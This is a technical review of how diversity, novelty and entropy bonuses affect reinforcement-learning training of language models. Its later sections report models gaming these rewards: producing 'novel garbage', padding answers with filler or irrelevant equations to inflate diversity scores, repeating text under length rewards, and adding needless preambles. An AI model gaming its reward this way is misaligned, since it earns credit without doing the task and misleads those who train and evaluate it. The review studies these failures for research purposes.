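On TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task, an average of four diversity measures improved over ordinary preference training by 16.66% for Gemma-2B and 6.22% for Gemma-7B. The average score from the reward model rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for Gemma-2B and stayed at 2.02 for Gemma-7B.

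Most of that improvement is in wording. For Gemma-2B, the measure of distinct word sequences rose by 33%, while the similarity between sentence embeddings fell by only 4%. Ordinary preference training had removed much of the variety the model had before reinforcement learning. The bonus recovered about 37% of the lost variety in word sequences and 18% of the lost variety in embeddings. For Gemma-7B, it recovered less than 8% on either measure. GPT-4o compared sets of ten summaries for 50 posts and judged the curiosity-trained model's set more diverse 58% of the time for Gemma-2B and 46% of the time for Gemma-7B.

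Sun and colleagues made only the less likely tokens, about 20% of the text, eligible for the bonus, which helped protect quality. When they extended it to every token, diversity stayed about the same but the reward score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below the score for training with no bonus.

Their published samples show a drawback that the average score doesn't reveal. In one post, a 23-year-old asks whether to borrow money for a master's degree. One of the curiosity-trained model's five summaries contains the non-word "grearndschools" and gives the writer a gender that the post never mentions. Another turns speech-language pathology into a mixture of speech, pharmacy and pediatric psychology. All five summaries from ordinary training are repetitive but readable. One example can't show how often this happens, but these are the kind of errors to expect from a bonus for unlikely tokens.

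### A quality threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes its title from a test in which a model had to name a shade of blue 100 times. The original Qwen3-8B model gave 18 different shades, and the trained one gave 40. The method, MoDA, puts a line such as "You are role 3" in the instructions and samples one response from each of six numbered roles. The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them must come from training. Without the line, the model gives an ordinary single answer.

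Each response earns a quality reward, a diversity bonus if it passes a threshold, and any penalties:

$$R_i = q_i + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau_x]\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

Here s_i is the reward model's score, q_i is a bounded function of how far that score lies above or below the threshold τ_x, and e_i is an embedding of the response.

The threshold depends on the prompt, because a score that is poor for an easy request may be good for a hard one. Before training, the reward model scores five responses from the original model, and the threshold is

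$$\tau_x = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where s̄ is the average of the five scores. If they are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A response could then score below four of the five originals and still qualify, so the gate excludes bad answers without requiring good ones.

Like the bonus in ExTra, the diversity bonus depends only on the most similar other response. If five of six responses recommend the same book, those five get almost no bonus and the sixth gets a large one. The penalties apply to responses over 512 tokens, to text in the wrong language, and to faulty formatting or mentions of the role label.

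#### Results

On held-out prompts from Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions, the average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.13 to 0.48. DivPO, which trains on pairs that favor rare good answers over common bad ones, reached 0.27, and DARLING reached 0.20 at most. With no role in the instructions, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

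More than four-fifths of that accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the original model had scored only 48% and 22%. Accuracy rose by about two points on school mathematics and fell by one on the knowledge test MMLU. When the model could reason before answering, its average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%. MoDA therefore seems to have preserved the model's abilities, but the ten-point gain is probably weak evidence for the value of diversity.

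The ablations show more about what the gate does. The last two columns give accuracy on the general benchmarks, first without a role in the instructions and then with one.

| Version | Embedding distance | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles without training | 0.145 | 62.9% | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
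| Sum without gate, λ = 1 | 0.204 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Sum without gate, λ = 10 | 0.976 | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Gate, one role | 0.239 | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Gate, six roles | 0.257 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 without the gate destroyed accuracy whenever the model had a role, but training with the gate remained stable at λ = 100. Training with one role produced almost as much variety as training with six, so the roles themselves added little.

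But a very high distance is not obviously good. Unrelated texts have embeddings with a cosine near zero, which corresponds to a distance near 1, and the version trained on diversity alone reached 0.993 while answering almost nothing correctly. When MoDA's model reasoned before answering, its distance on Infinite-Chat was 0.909, but the paper reports general benchmark accuracy instead of scoring the quality of those answers directly. On NoveltyBench, which does score answer quality, that model's distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80 and its quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the model answered without reasoning first, distance and quality both improved on NoveltyBench, with quality rising from 4.58 to 5.47.

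MoDA barely helped on PreScience, where the model proposes a future paper from earlier research. Distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

The samples in *Forty Shades of Blue* show how a response can pass the gate while following the request less closely. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles name six books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but also *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which are less obvious fits. When asked for a rum cocktail, the original model alternates between piña coladas and margaritas, which are normally made with tequila. MoDA offers a mojito and five drinks that appear to be invented. One, the "Phantom of the Caribbean", is close to a piña colada with lime.

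### Quality as a constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, avoid choosing a price for diversity. They ask for the policy with the highest entropy over whole responses among those whose average reward is at least as high as ordinary preference training would achieve:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \ge R$$

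QEMPO's solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(κr), where r is the response's reward and κ depends on how strict the constraint is. Ordinary preference training also weights each response by its probability under the reference model, so two equally good responses that start at 20% and 2% keep their ratio of 10 to 1. QEMPO makes them equally likely. A second version also limits drift from the reference model, which shrinks the ratio only partway, for example to about 3 to 1.

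Dropping the reference model also removes a safeguard. The formula treats every possible string as a candidate, and nonsense strings far outnumber sensible ones. If there were a million nonsense responses for every good one, more than half the output would be nonsense unless the reward gap reached 13.8/κ. The method therefore needs a reward model that gives nonsense low scores even when it is unlike any text people have compared. The constraint also applies to the average across responses, so excellent responses can make up for poor ones, whereas MoDA checks each response.

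In practice the constraint is less strict than it sounds. When training on a fixed set of comparisons, Pan and colleagues set κ by hand and use the DPO loss with the reference model removed. QEMPO had higher diversity and quality than ordinary preference training on all four models they tested. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a combined diversity score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench rose from 36.95 to 38.72, and quality, as scored by GPT-4o, rose from 7.90 to 7.92. The wording component of the diversity score rose by 3.4 points and the meaning component by 0.9. The version that limits drift was less reliable. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it gave the most diverse responses, but its quality was 7.31, against 7.80 for ordinary training.

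Pan and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems, generating new responses during training. Entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply, because the model could improve its objective by making wrong answers more random. They stabilized training by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs. This fix requires known correct answers, so when only a reward model is available, the closest substitute is a threshold like MoDA's.

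### What a reward model overlooks

Unlike an answer checker, a reward model scores the whole response, so it can penalize the kind of padding that DARLING's word-sequence variant added around its answers.

However, a reward model penalizes only the flaws it learned to penalize from its training data. MoDA's reward model did not prevent language mixing, so the method needed a separate penalty, and the model GLM-4-9B needed a much larger one. The same reward model tends to score long answers higher, even when the question needs only a few words. GLM-4-9B learned to open with needless preambles, and its quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the preambles raised it to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the loss.

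Scores from the reward model used in training can't establish whether quality was maintained, because training has already optimized them. Sun and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o to compare summaries from two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with curiosity training and one with ordinary training. GPT-4o preferred the curiosity-trained model's summary in 27 of 50 comparisons and the other model's in 23. This is consistent with equal quality, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in 50 comparisons.

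Diversity bonuses probably make this weakness worse, since they push the model toward text that annotators have rarely judged, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. The optimistic methods would correct such mistakes by collecting new human judgments of the unfamiliar responses. But COPO gets its judgments from a fixed ranking model, so its exploration can reveal only which responses that model ranks highly. The curiosity method and MoDA also keep their reward models fixed, so an overrated kind of response can keep receiving both a good score and a bonus for being different.

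## The case for keeping the bonus out of the final model's reward

The checker in mathematics training scores only the final answer, so a model could forget most of what it knows about history or medicine and still earn full reward. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) therefore argue that a novelty bonus shouldn't be part of the reward for a model that people will use.

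A bonus pushes the model toward unfamiliar approaches, most of which fail, so the model gets worse for a while. An agent learning a maze from scratch has little knowledge to lose, but a language model stores its general knowledge in the same weights that training changes. If exploration damages those weights, the correctness reward can repair the model's mathematics but not its other knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore object to where the bonus is applied, not to novelty itself.

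One possible reply is to design the bonus so that it doesn't change which policy is best. Hu, Zhang and colleagues present DIVER's bonus this way, as potential-based shaping. This classical technique gives every state a potential Φ and adds the change in potential at each step. The changes cancel along the way, so the total added is

$$\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

The DIVER paper includes a theorem that its diversity bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the standard guarantee for potential-based reward shaping requires every response to end at the same potential, and in DIVER the end potential is the diversity of the finished response. Two correct responses with diversities of 0.2 and 0.6 therefore get different total rewards, and the best policy prefers the second. If only correct responses can earn the bonus, a correct response still always scores higher than a wrong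 one, but this guarantee doesn't cover abilities that the training problems don't test.

### A direct test on three small models

Punjwani and Goldblum built the same protection into their test. The reward was

$$R = r + \lambda\, b\,\mathbf{1}[r = 1] + p$$

where r is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, b is the novelty bonus, and p is a penalty between −1 and 0 for responses close to the length limit. A correct response gets at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, whatever the weight λ. The bonus came from random network distillation, the prediction-error method behind IMAGINE, applied here to the model's own internal vectors at three depths.

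They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B for 300 steps, with four problems per step and 16 responses per problem. They used DAPO, the strongest of three standard methods they tried, as the baseline. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks, with λ = 0.5 for the bonus.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 / 73.8 | 45.6 / 74.6 | 45.1 / 74.4 |
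| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 / 79.9 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 62.2 / 80.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 / 56.5 | 29.6 / 60.1 | 29.2 / 59.2 |

The bonus runs improved on the untrained models but trailed DAPO for every model at every k measured, though by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. If the bonus made no difference, it would still trail on all three models by chance about one time in eight. A second experiment, with bonus weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds, provides better evidence, as average mathematics accuracy again fell below DAPO's.

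The bonus increased diversity. In 64 responses to each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 8.94 distinct final answers before training, 8.50 after DAPO and 9.39 with the bonus. The share of four-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.308 with DAPO to 0.342 with the bonus. But an AIME problem has only one right answer, so nearly all the additional answers were wrong.

The more serious finding is that training with the bonus improved mathematics but lowered performance on a suite of other tests below that of the untrained model. Punjwani and Goldblum tested general knowledge with MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, logic puzzles with ZebraLogic, and instruction following with IFEval. They call the drops modest at this scale and speculate that larger training runs could do much more damage.

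They measure the fall relative to the model before training, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to deploy the result. But this comparison doesn't show that the bonus caused the fall, because training on mathematics alone may also erode other abilities. On the Spider database benchmark, for example, MERCI's pass@16 was below the untrained model's but above plain GRPO's, so the bonus may have limited the loss. DIVER also beat its closest rival on science and general knowledge, so a bonus doesn't always reduce general ability relative to the alternatives.

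Punjwani and Goldblum also measured faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, and found that it typically declined in models trained with the bonus. An answer checker can't catch this either, because it gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### A separate model that explores

Their remedy, Exploration-Distillation, gives the bonus to a model that nobody will use. One round works as follows:

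1. A copy of the model, the explorer, trains for 200 steps with the bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's correct responses that finish within the token limit and contain no repetition loops. It then takes the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Another copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student trains for 100 steps with DAPO, and only correctness counts.

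After one round, Qwen3-1.7B reached an average pass@1 of 48.9%, compared with 45.6% for DAPO and 47.3% for DAPO with four times as many steps. Dividing the same 300 steps among several explorers and rounds raised average pass@1 to 51.8% and pass@64 to 83.0%. The other two models also improved. Punjwani and Goldblum report that the student also did not lose its general abilities.

The filter and the final training both seem necessary. On AIME 2024, the full procedure reached 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. Imitating unfiltered solutions and then training gave 49.8%, as did imitating filtered solutions with no further training.

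The novelty bonus's own contribution is less clear. The paper's tables include no explorer trained without a bonus, so the gain could come largely from restarting the model on its own short, correct solutions. The student also used a learning rate one fifth of DAPO's, which may have helped by itself. Replacing random network distillation with the elliptical bonus gave 48.1%, and a bonus for distance from recent correct solutions gave 47.4%. Both beat DAPO, which could mean that any reasonable novelty signal works or that the signal matters less than the procedure around it.

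The separation does not fully protect the final model either. An explorer trained with λ = 2 gave 23.6 distinct answers per AIME 2024 problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model. With λ = 0.5, the student gave 9.9.

The figures also contain an unexplained gap. The explorer with λ = 0.5 gave 12.6 distinct answers after 200 steps, while DAPO with the same bonus gave 9.4 after 300. By Punjwani and Goldblum's description, the two should be nearly the same training run at different lengths. Perhaps variety fell in the last 100 steps. If so, the direct test partly shows the effect of training too long with a bonus.

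*TREK* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work between two methods, using distillation to introduce solutions that a model never samples on hard problems and then reinforcement learning to refine them.

*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) kept diversity out of the reward and still lost a lot of accuracy. When enough of a model's responses to a problem are correct, the method stops ordinary training on that problem. It then shows the model one of its solutions and prompts it for a genuinely different one, and a larger model checks whether the result is sound and distinct. The model then learns to imitate the new solution along with its shortest correct one.

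At step 6,000, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method had a pass@1 of 55.5% on hard MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. Its peak pass@16 was about the same, at 89.8% compared with 91.0% for GRPO. A version that switched the method on only after 5,000 steps of GRPO had a higher peak pass@16 than GRPO on the harder Omni-MATH benchmark (46.0% compared with 41.3%), but its scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

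Exploration-Distillation ends each round by training the student on correctness alone, whereas ROAM-GRPO keeps mixing imitation into the training and removes problems the model solves reliably from reinforcement learning. Either difference could explain the lost accuracy. So even when diversity is removed from the reward, what replaces it can make the model less reliable.

### Weak and null results elsewhere

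Only a few other studies test a bonus without having proposed it, and some of their negative results are weaker than they look.

Zhai and colleagues' search model solved 78 of 100 two-step questions within 64 attempts when trained with a document bonus, and 81 without it. But a memory conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The run without the bonus had also reached only 78 at step 850, so the bonus run was not behind for its stage of training. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative and plan to repeat the experiment.

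*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, GRPO with an entropy bonus, and DIVER on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 256 responses to each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2026. The entropy bonus scored close to GRPO, and below it at small k. DIVER scored slightly higher than GRPO, mostly at large k. This is one of the few outside tests of a diversity bonus, and it supports a modest benefit. However, it covers only 60 problems, and Kim and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the methods they compared it with.

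The entropy bonus came from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which compared two ways of applying it. Adding entropy to the advantage gave slightly higher training rewards late in the run, but an ordinary entropy term in the training objective made entropy jump after step 1,500, a sign of unstable training.

#### Groups with no learning signal

Supporters of bonuses often point to problems where every response fails. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) tested whether more random word choice helps with these problems, using an entropy term, a higher sampling temperature, and a penalty that restrains the tokens most responsible for falling entropy. They counted a problem as rescued if a method found at least one correct response in a group of 16 where GRPO found none, and as lost if the reverse happened.

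None of the three rescued more problems than it lost. The higher temperature lost many more, because it often produced responses with no readable answer. The entropy term kept responses well formed, but most of the variety it added was incorrect. The term lowered average accuracy from 43.0% to 42.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 45.4% to 43.0% on a Qwen mathematics model of the same size.

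Venkatkrishna and colleagues say the problem is that a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common without changing their ranking. If the model ranks a useful first step below ten useless ones, it still does so at a higher temperature. Their method adds small random changes to the model's weights, which can reorder the tokens. It gained more solved problems than it lost and raised the two averages to 44.0% and 46.9%.

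Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved in up to 128 attempts. Plain reinforcement learning eventually produced some correct responses on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus left that share about the same, and entropy rose so sharply that the model never recovered. Training directly on pass@k didn't help either, and larger values of k made the results worse. Starting some attempts with the opening of a human solution did help.

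*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports the same barrier in a simpler setting. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The training objective was to get at least one of several attempts right, which encourages varied attempts, but the model never succeeded. The same objective worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes each, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own implementation, so they may not have matched the original method exactly.

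If every response is wrong, a bonus that goes only to correct responses provides no training signal, and neither does the task reward.

#### Why entropy terms often disappoint

The methods that failed in these studies of hard problems either changed how randomly a model chooses its next token or trained on the best of several attempts. None was a novelty or group diversity bonus. There are theoretical reasons to expect trouble from entropy bonuses in particular. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes their small benefits to the huge number of possible responses, of which very few are right.

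*TRE* (2026) adds that an entropy term moves probability to the many tokens that make no sense in context, and that the resulting errors build up as responses get longer. If the term causes a fatal error once every 1,000 tokens, for example, it ruins about 3% of 32-token responses and 40% of 512-token responses. In experiments on Countdown, a very small entropy weight helped when responses were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512.

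A better-controlled entropy term may still work. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusted the term during training to keep entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than that of a model trained without the term, which leveled off early.

### Why the results differ

Most papers that introduce a bonus report gains, including the MERCI, DIVER and DARLING papers. Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of baseline. In Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, plain GRPO gave Qwen3-1.7B an average accuracy of 43.9%. DAPO with the bonus gave 45.1%, which is more than a point above plain GRPO but about half a point below DAPO alone. DARLING's quality gain on open-ended prompts also shrinks by more than half when the baseline is a better version of GRPO.

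Weak baselines can't explain all of the gains, though. MERCI improved on DAPO in two separate studies, but the studies share a lead author, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

A more likely cause is how much the ordinary training had reduced variety. In Song and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered one model's pass@32 by about 11 points, which left a lot for a bonus to preserve. In Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, DAPO raised pass@64 on all three models, so there was no loss of breadth to repair at the values of k they tested. DAPO already makes it easier for rare tokens to gain probability, and 300 steps on about 1,200 problems may be too few for diversity to collapse. Zhai and colleagues' search model had not narrowed either, averaging 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts after plain training, compared with 40.1 before.

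The benefit of exploration probably also depends on the starting model. Kim and colleagues applied their exploration method to four Qwen3 models. It improved average scores by 18.0% and 12.0% on two base models, but by only 3.4% on an instruction-tuned model and 2.2% on one already tuned for long reasoning. They suggest that exploration helps most when earlier tuning hasn't already narrowed the model's choices. The reasoning model also had less room to improve, since it scored 70% on AIME 2024 after GRPO. All three of Punjwani and Goldblum's models had been through earlier tuning, but they gained several points from Exploration-Distillation, so they still had room to improve.

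Larger groups should also make a bonus less useful, because rare correct solutions appear in them more often without one. A correct solution with a probability of 2% appears in 15% of groups of eight, the size that Song and colleagues used, and in 28% of groups of 16, the size in the direct test. This is an inference from arithmetic, and measuring how much group size matters in training would require an experiment that varies it with and without a bonus.

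In the direct test, Punjwani and Goldblum also added only one kind of bonus to the final model's reward, random network distillation. They tried the elliptical and distance-based bonuses only on explorers. IMAGINE gained from random network distillation too, but it gives the bonus only to wrong responses, the reverse of Punjwani and Goldblum's rule. Their result is therefore good evidence against the design they tested, but weaker evidence against group diversity bonuses such as DARLING's, which compare responses differently.

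Random variation could explain many of the smaller differences on both sides. Many of the reported gains and losses are smaller than the spread between Song and colleagues' repeated runs, and some come from a single run. Punjwani and Goldblum's experiment with different weights used three seeds, which still leaves effects of half a point uncertain.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The direct test used models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the other weak or null results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion, and most of the positive results come from models with 1.7 to 14 billion. DARLING's 70-billion-parameter model is an exception, but Li and colleagues trained it on open-ended prompts. A larger model has more general knowledge to lose, as Punjwani and Goldblum fear, but it may also need smaller changes to learn a new approach. None of these experiments measures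 how the damage from a bonus changes with model size.

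## What models do when every response can earn the bonus

In their direct test, Punjwani and Goldblum gave the novelty bonus only to correct responses. When they gave it to every response, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward just by writing what they call "novel garbage". DIVER also limits its bonus to correct responses, and the paper includes a test without this limit.

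### Why the bonus can win

On a hard problem, a model rarely produces a correct answer but can easily produce an unusual one. Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every response also earns λ times its diversity, with λ = 2. A wrong response with a diversity of 0.9 gets 1.8, while a correct one with a diversity of 0.2 gets 1.4. In general, a wrong response earns more than a correct one whenever its diversity is higher by more than 1/λ.

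Even with a smaller weight, nonsense can get a higher average reward than an honest attempt at a hard problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues list a weight of 0.1 for DIVER and cap diversity at 0.65, so the bonus is at most 0.065 and no wrong response can outscore a correct one. But the model rarely gets a hard problem right. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds 2% of the time and has a diversity of 0.3. Its average reward is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. Nonsense that is never correct but always reaches the cap gets 0.065. With these numbers, nonsense gets a higher average reward on any problem that the model solves less than 3.5% of the time.

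GRPO makes this worse. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct response. In those groups, the only differences in reward come from the bonus. Suppose a group of four wrong responses has diversities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The bonus weight λ cancels in the division, so the advantages are the same whether λ is 0.1 or 2, and even a small weight gives the bonus its full effect when every response is wrong.

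Song and colleagues' count-bonus method and IMAGINE both add the bonus after GRPO has standardized the rewards, so the weight still limits the bonus. This may be part of the reason that both methods could reward wrong answers and still improve results. Tuyls and colleagues add their bonus before standardization, and they removed it from groups with no correct response because it hurt performance there.

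Wrong responses can also be more varied to begin with, since a problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared DIVER with a version of GRPO that lets rare tokens gain probability more easily. The GRPO model's responses were more diverse on all four measures, including wording (0.805, against 0.702 for DIVER), but its average accuracy was lower (40.7%, against 43.1%).

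In one example, the correct answer is 12. DIVER's two solutions both reach it through the expression 2^(k−1). The GRPO model's two responses make different mistakes and arrive at 2010 and 2011. A diversity measure that ignores correctness could easily score the GRPO pair higher.

### DIVER's four-way comparison

Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained DIVER with four rules for who earns the diversity bonus:

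- **Correct responses only.** This is the standard method, and it avoided the problems that the other three rules caused.
- **All responses.** Responses became much longer and test accuracy fell severely.
- **Wrong responses only.** Length and accuracy went the same way as when all responses earned the bonus.
- **All responses, with a penalty for length.** The penalty curbed the growth in length, but accuracy was still poor.

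They show the results as training curves and don't state the size of the losses. The responses could have grown much longer, since those in the main experiments averaged about 1,600 to 1,800 tokens and the limit was 8,192.

The most informative result is that accuracy fell when only wrong responses could earn the bonus. If this run used the listed weight and cap, a correct response still earned 1 and a wrong one at most 0.065, so the drop fits the explanation that the damage comes from groups with no correct response, where the bonus alone determines the update.

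The run with a length penalty suggests that long responses were not the only cause of the lost accuracy. With length penalized, the model's responses presumably differed in other ways. However, none of the four runs combined a length penalty with a bonus for correct responses only, so the penalty itself could have caused some of the loss.

When only correct responses could earn the bonus in DIVER, changing its weight made little difference, and even a relatively large weight lowered accuracy only slightly. For DIVER, which responses can earn the bonus seems to matter more than its weight.

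Methods other than DIVER also carry this risk. *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that a model rewarded only for diversity can exploit the reward with responses that are irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long or superficially different.

### How length raises a diversity score

DIVER's measure of wording makes long responses look different even when they contain nothing new. BLEU takes the short word sequences in one response and finds the share that also appear in another. Each sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in the other response. If response i is longer than response j, most of its sequences may therefore have nothing to match, and

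$$1-\text{BLEU}(o_i,o_j)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{length of } o_j}{\text{length of } o_i}$$

A response four times as long as the others in its group has a textual diversity of at least 0.75, even if it copies one of them word for word and then adds filler. A response only about 2.9 times as long reaches DIVER's cap of 0.65. The filler can be a single repeated sentence, because the extra copies have no matches.

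BLEU also penalizes a response for being shorter than the one it is compared with. A response half as long scores at most 0.37 on BLEU, and so at least 0.63 on diversity. The diversity measure therefore rewards responses for being either longer or shorter, which doesn't by itself explain why they grew.

This could happen because longer responses dilute the text they share. Responses to the same problem have some text in common, such as the restated question and the standard setup. If that shared text takes 300 tokens, it makes up half of a 600-token response but only 5% of a 6,000-token one. When every response adds its own unrelated text, all their diversity scores rise.

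DIVER's measure of formulas has a similar weakness. Suppose three of a response's ten formulas are unique to it. If the model adds 20 irrelevant equations that no other response contains, such as 17 × 23 = 391, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.77. Repeating an equation doesn't help, because the measure counts each distinct formula once. A model can also exploit both weaknesses after a correct answer, and Chen and colleagues saw a model pad its correct answers in this way.

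One possible defense is to score only the beginning of each response, so that later text can't raise the bonus. Hu, Zhang and colleagues measured diversity over the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens. Short windows reduced performance, and scoring the full response worked best. The later parts of a response apparently contain useful variety, though they also leave room for filler.

### Repetition under rewards for longer reasoning

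Some researchers reward length directly, hoping that a model that writes more will reason more carefully. A length reward creates the same incentive as a diversity bonus when wrong responses can earn it.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (February 2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that depended partly on length. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The reward pushed length up more strongly when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic for hard problems. A penalty on repeated word sequences shortened the reasoning and improved test results. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response.

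*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports the same behavior under length-based rewards. It also adds a penalty for repeating too many three-word sequences.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward that always ranks correct responses above wrong ones but favors longer responses within each group. It reports that models can exploit length-biased rewards. Ranking correct responses above wrong ones is therefore probably not enough to prevent exploitation if wrong responses can still earn a bonus.

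Models rewarded for length sometimes learn to backtrack and check their work instead of just repeating themselves. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models rewarded for taking more steps, whether or not the answer was correct. It also reports gains of 23% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 and 10% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024.

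One example asks how likely a three-digit number ending in 0 is to be divisible by 4. The model trained only on correctness gives 2/9, which is wrong. The model trained with the length reward reaches the correct answer, 1/2, by step 7 and continues until at least step 23. It checks the answer in other ways but also restates it several times, so verification and repetition are hard to distinguish. The reported gains are relative to the models before this training, and the correctness reward alone would probably have produced part of them.

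*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) gives another counterexample, a model trained on format and length without an answer key. It repeated itself a lot at first, as did a model trained on correctness, mostly through formatting errors such as stacked answer boxes. The repetition faded after 15 training steps and stayed low. A model rewarded for length can therefore still write sensible text, although the evidence doesn't show which features of the reward kept the repetition low.

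### Novel but wrong text

The "novel garbage" that Punjwani and Goldblum describe probably has a different cause from the growth in DIVER's responses. Their bonus comes from a predictor's error on the model's internal vectors, averaged over all the tokens in a response, so adding more of the same text doesn't raise the bonus, but adding text unlike what the predictor has recently trained on does. The predictor keeps learning throughout training, so the model has to keep finding new kinds of nonsense to earn the same bonus. They mention the problem in one sentence and give no figures, so it isn't clear how quickly it appeared or how much it reduced accuracy.

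Other bonuses that wrong responses can earn have done less damage. Zhai and colleagues saw no improvement from their document bonus, but they report no collapse, although the run ended early. The bonus was either 1 or 0 for each response, so extra text couldn't increase it. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus for improbable responses, which hurt performance on MATH500 but improved it on Countdown.

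### Whether DIVER's theorem offers protection

Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding diversity directly to the reward could change which policy is best. They try to avoid this with potential-based shaping, using the diversity d of the text written so far as the potential. With a discount factor γ, the step rewards for a response of T tokens add up as follows:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\, d(s_{t+1})-d(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T d(s_T)-d(s_0)=\gamma^T d(o)$$

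Here s_t is the question plus the first t tokens, and o is the finished response. The starting term vanishes because the diversity of the question alone is defined as zero. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total is d(o), the same bonus that adding diversity directly would give.

According to their theorem, this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged for any constant λ. The example with λ = 2 contradicts this, because the correct response has the higher task reward (1 versus 0) but the wrong one has the higher shaped reward (1.8 versus 1.4).

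The theorem follows a classical 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* what this result requires when a task ends after a finite number of steps. As in the sum above, shaping changes the total reward only through the starting and final potentials. Only the final potential can affect the choice of policy, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends but not where it starts.

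In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, shaping makes their totals 110 and 1,000, so the agent prefers the worse ending. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly more general condition, that the final term doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

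The DIVER paper cites *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) for its use of shaping. Müller and Kudenko also require the final potential to be zero, and they extend this requirement to episodes that stop at a fixed length limit. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) had earlier raised the problem for exploration bonuses and also set the final potential to zero.

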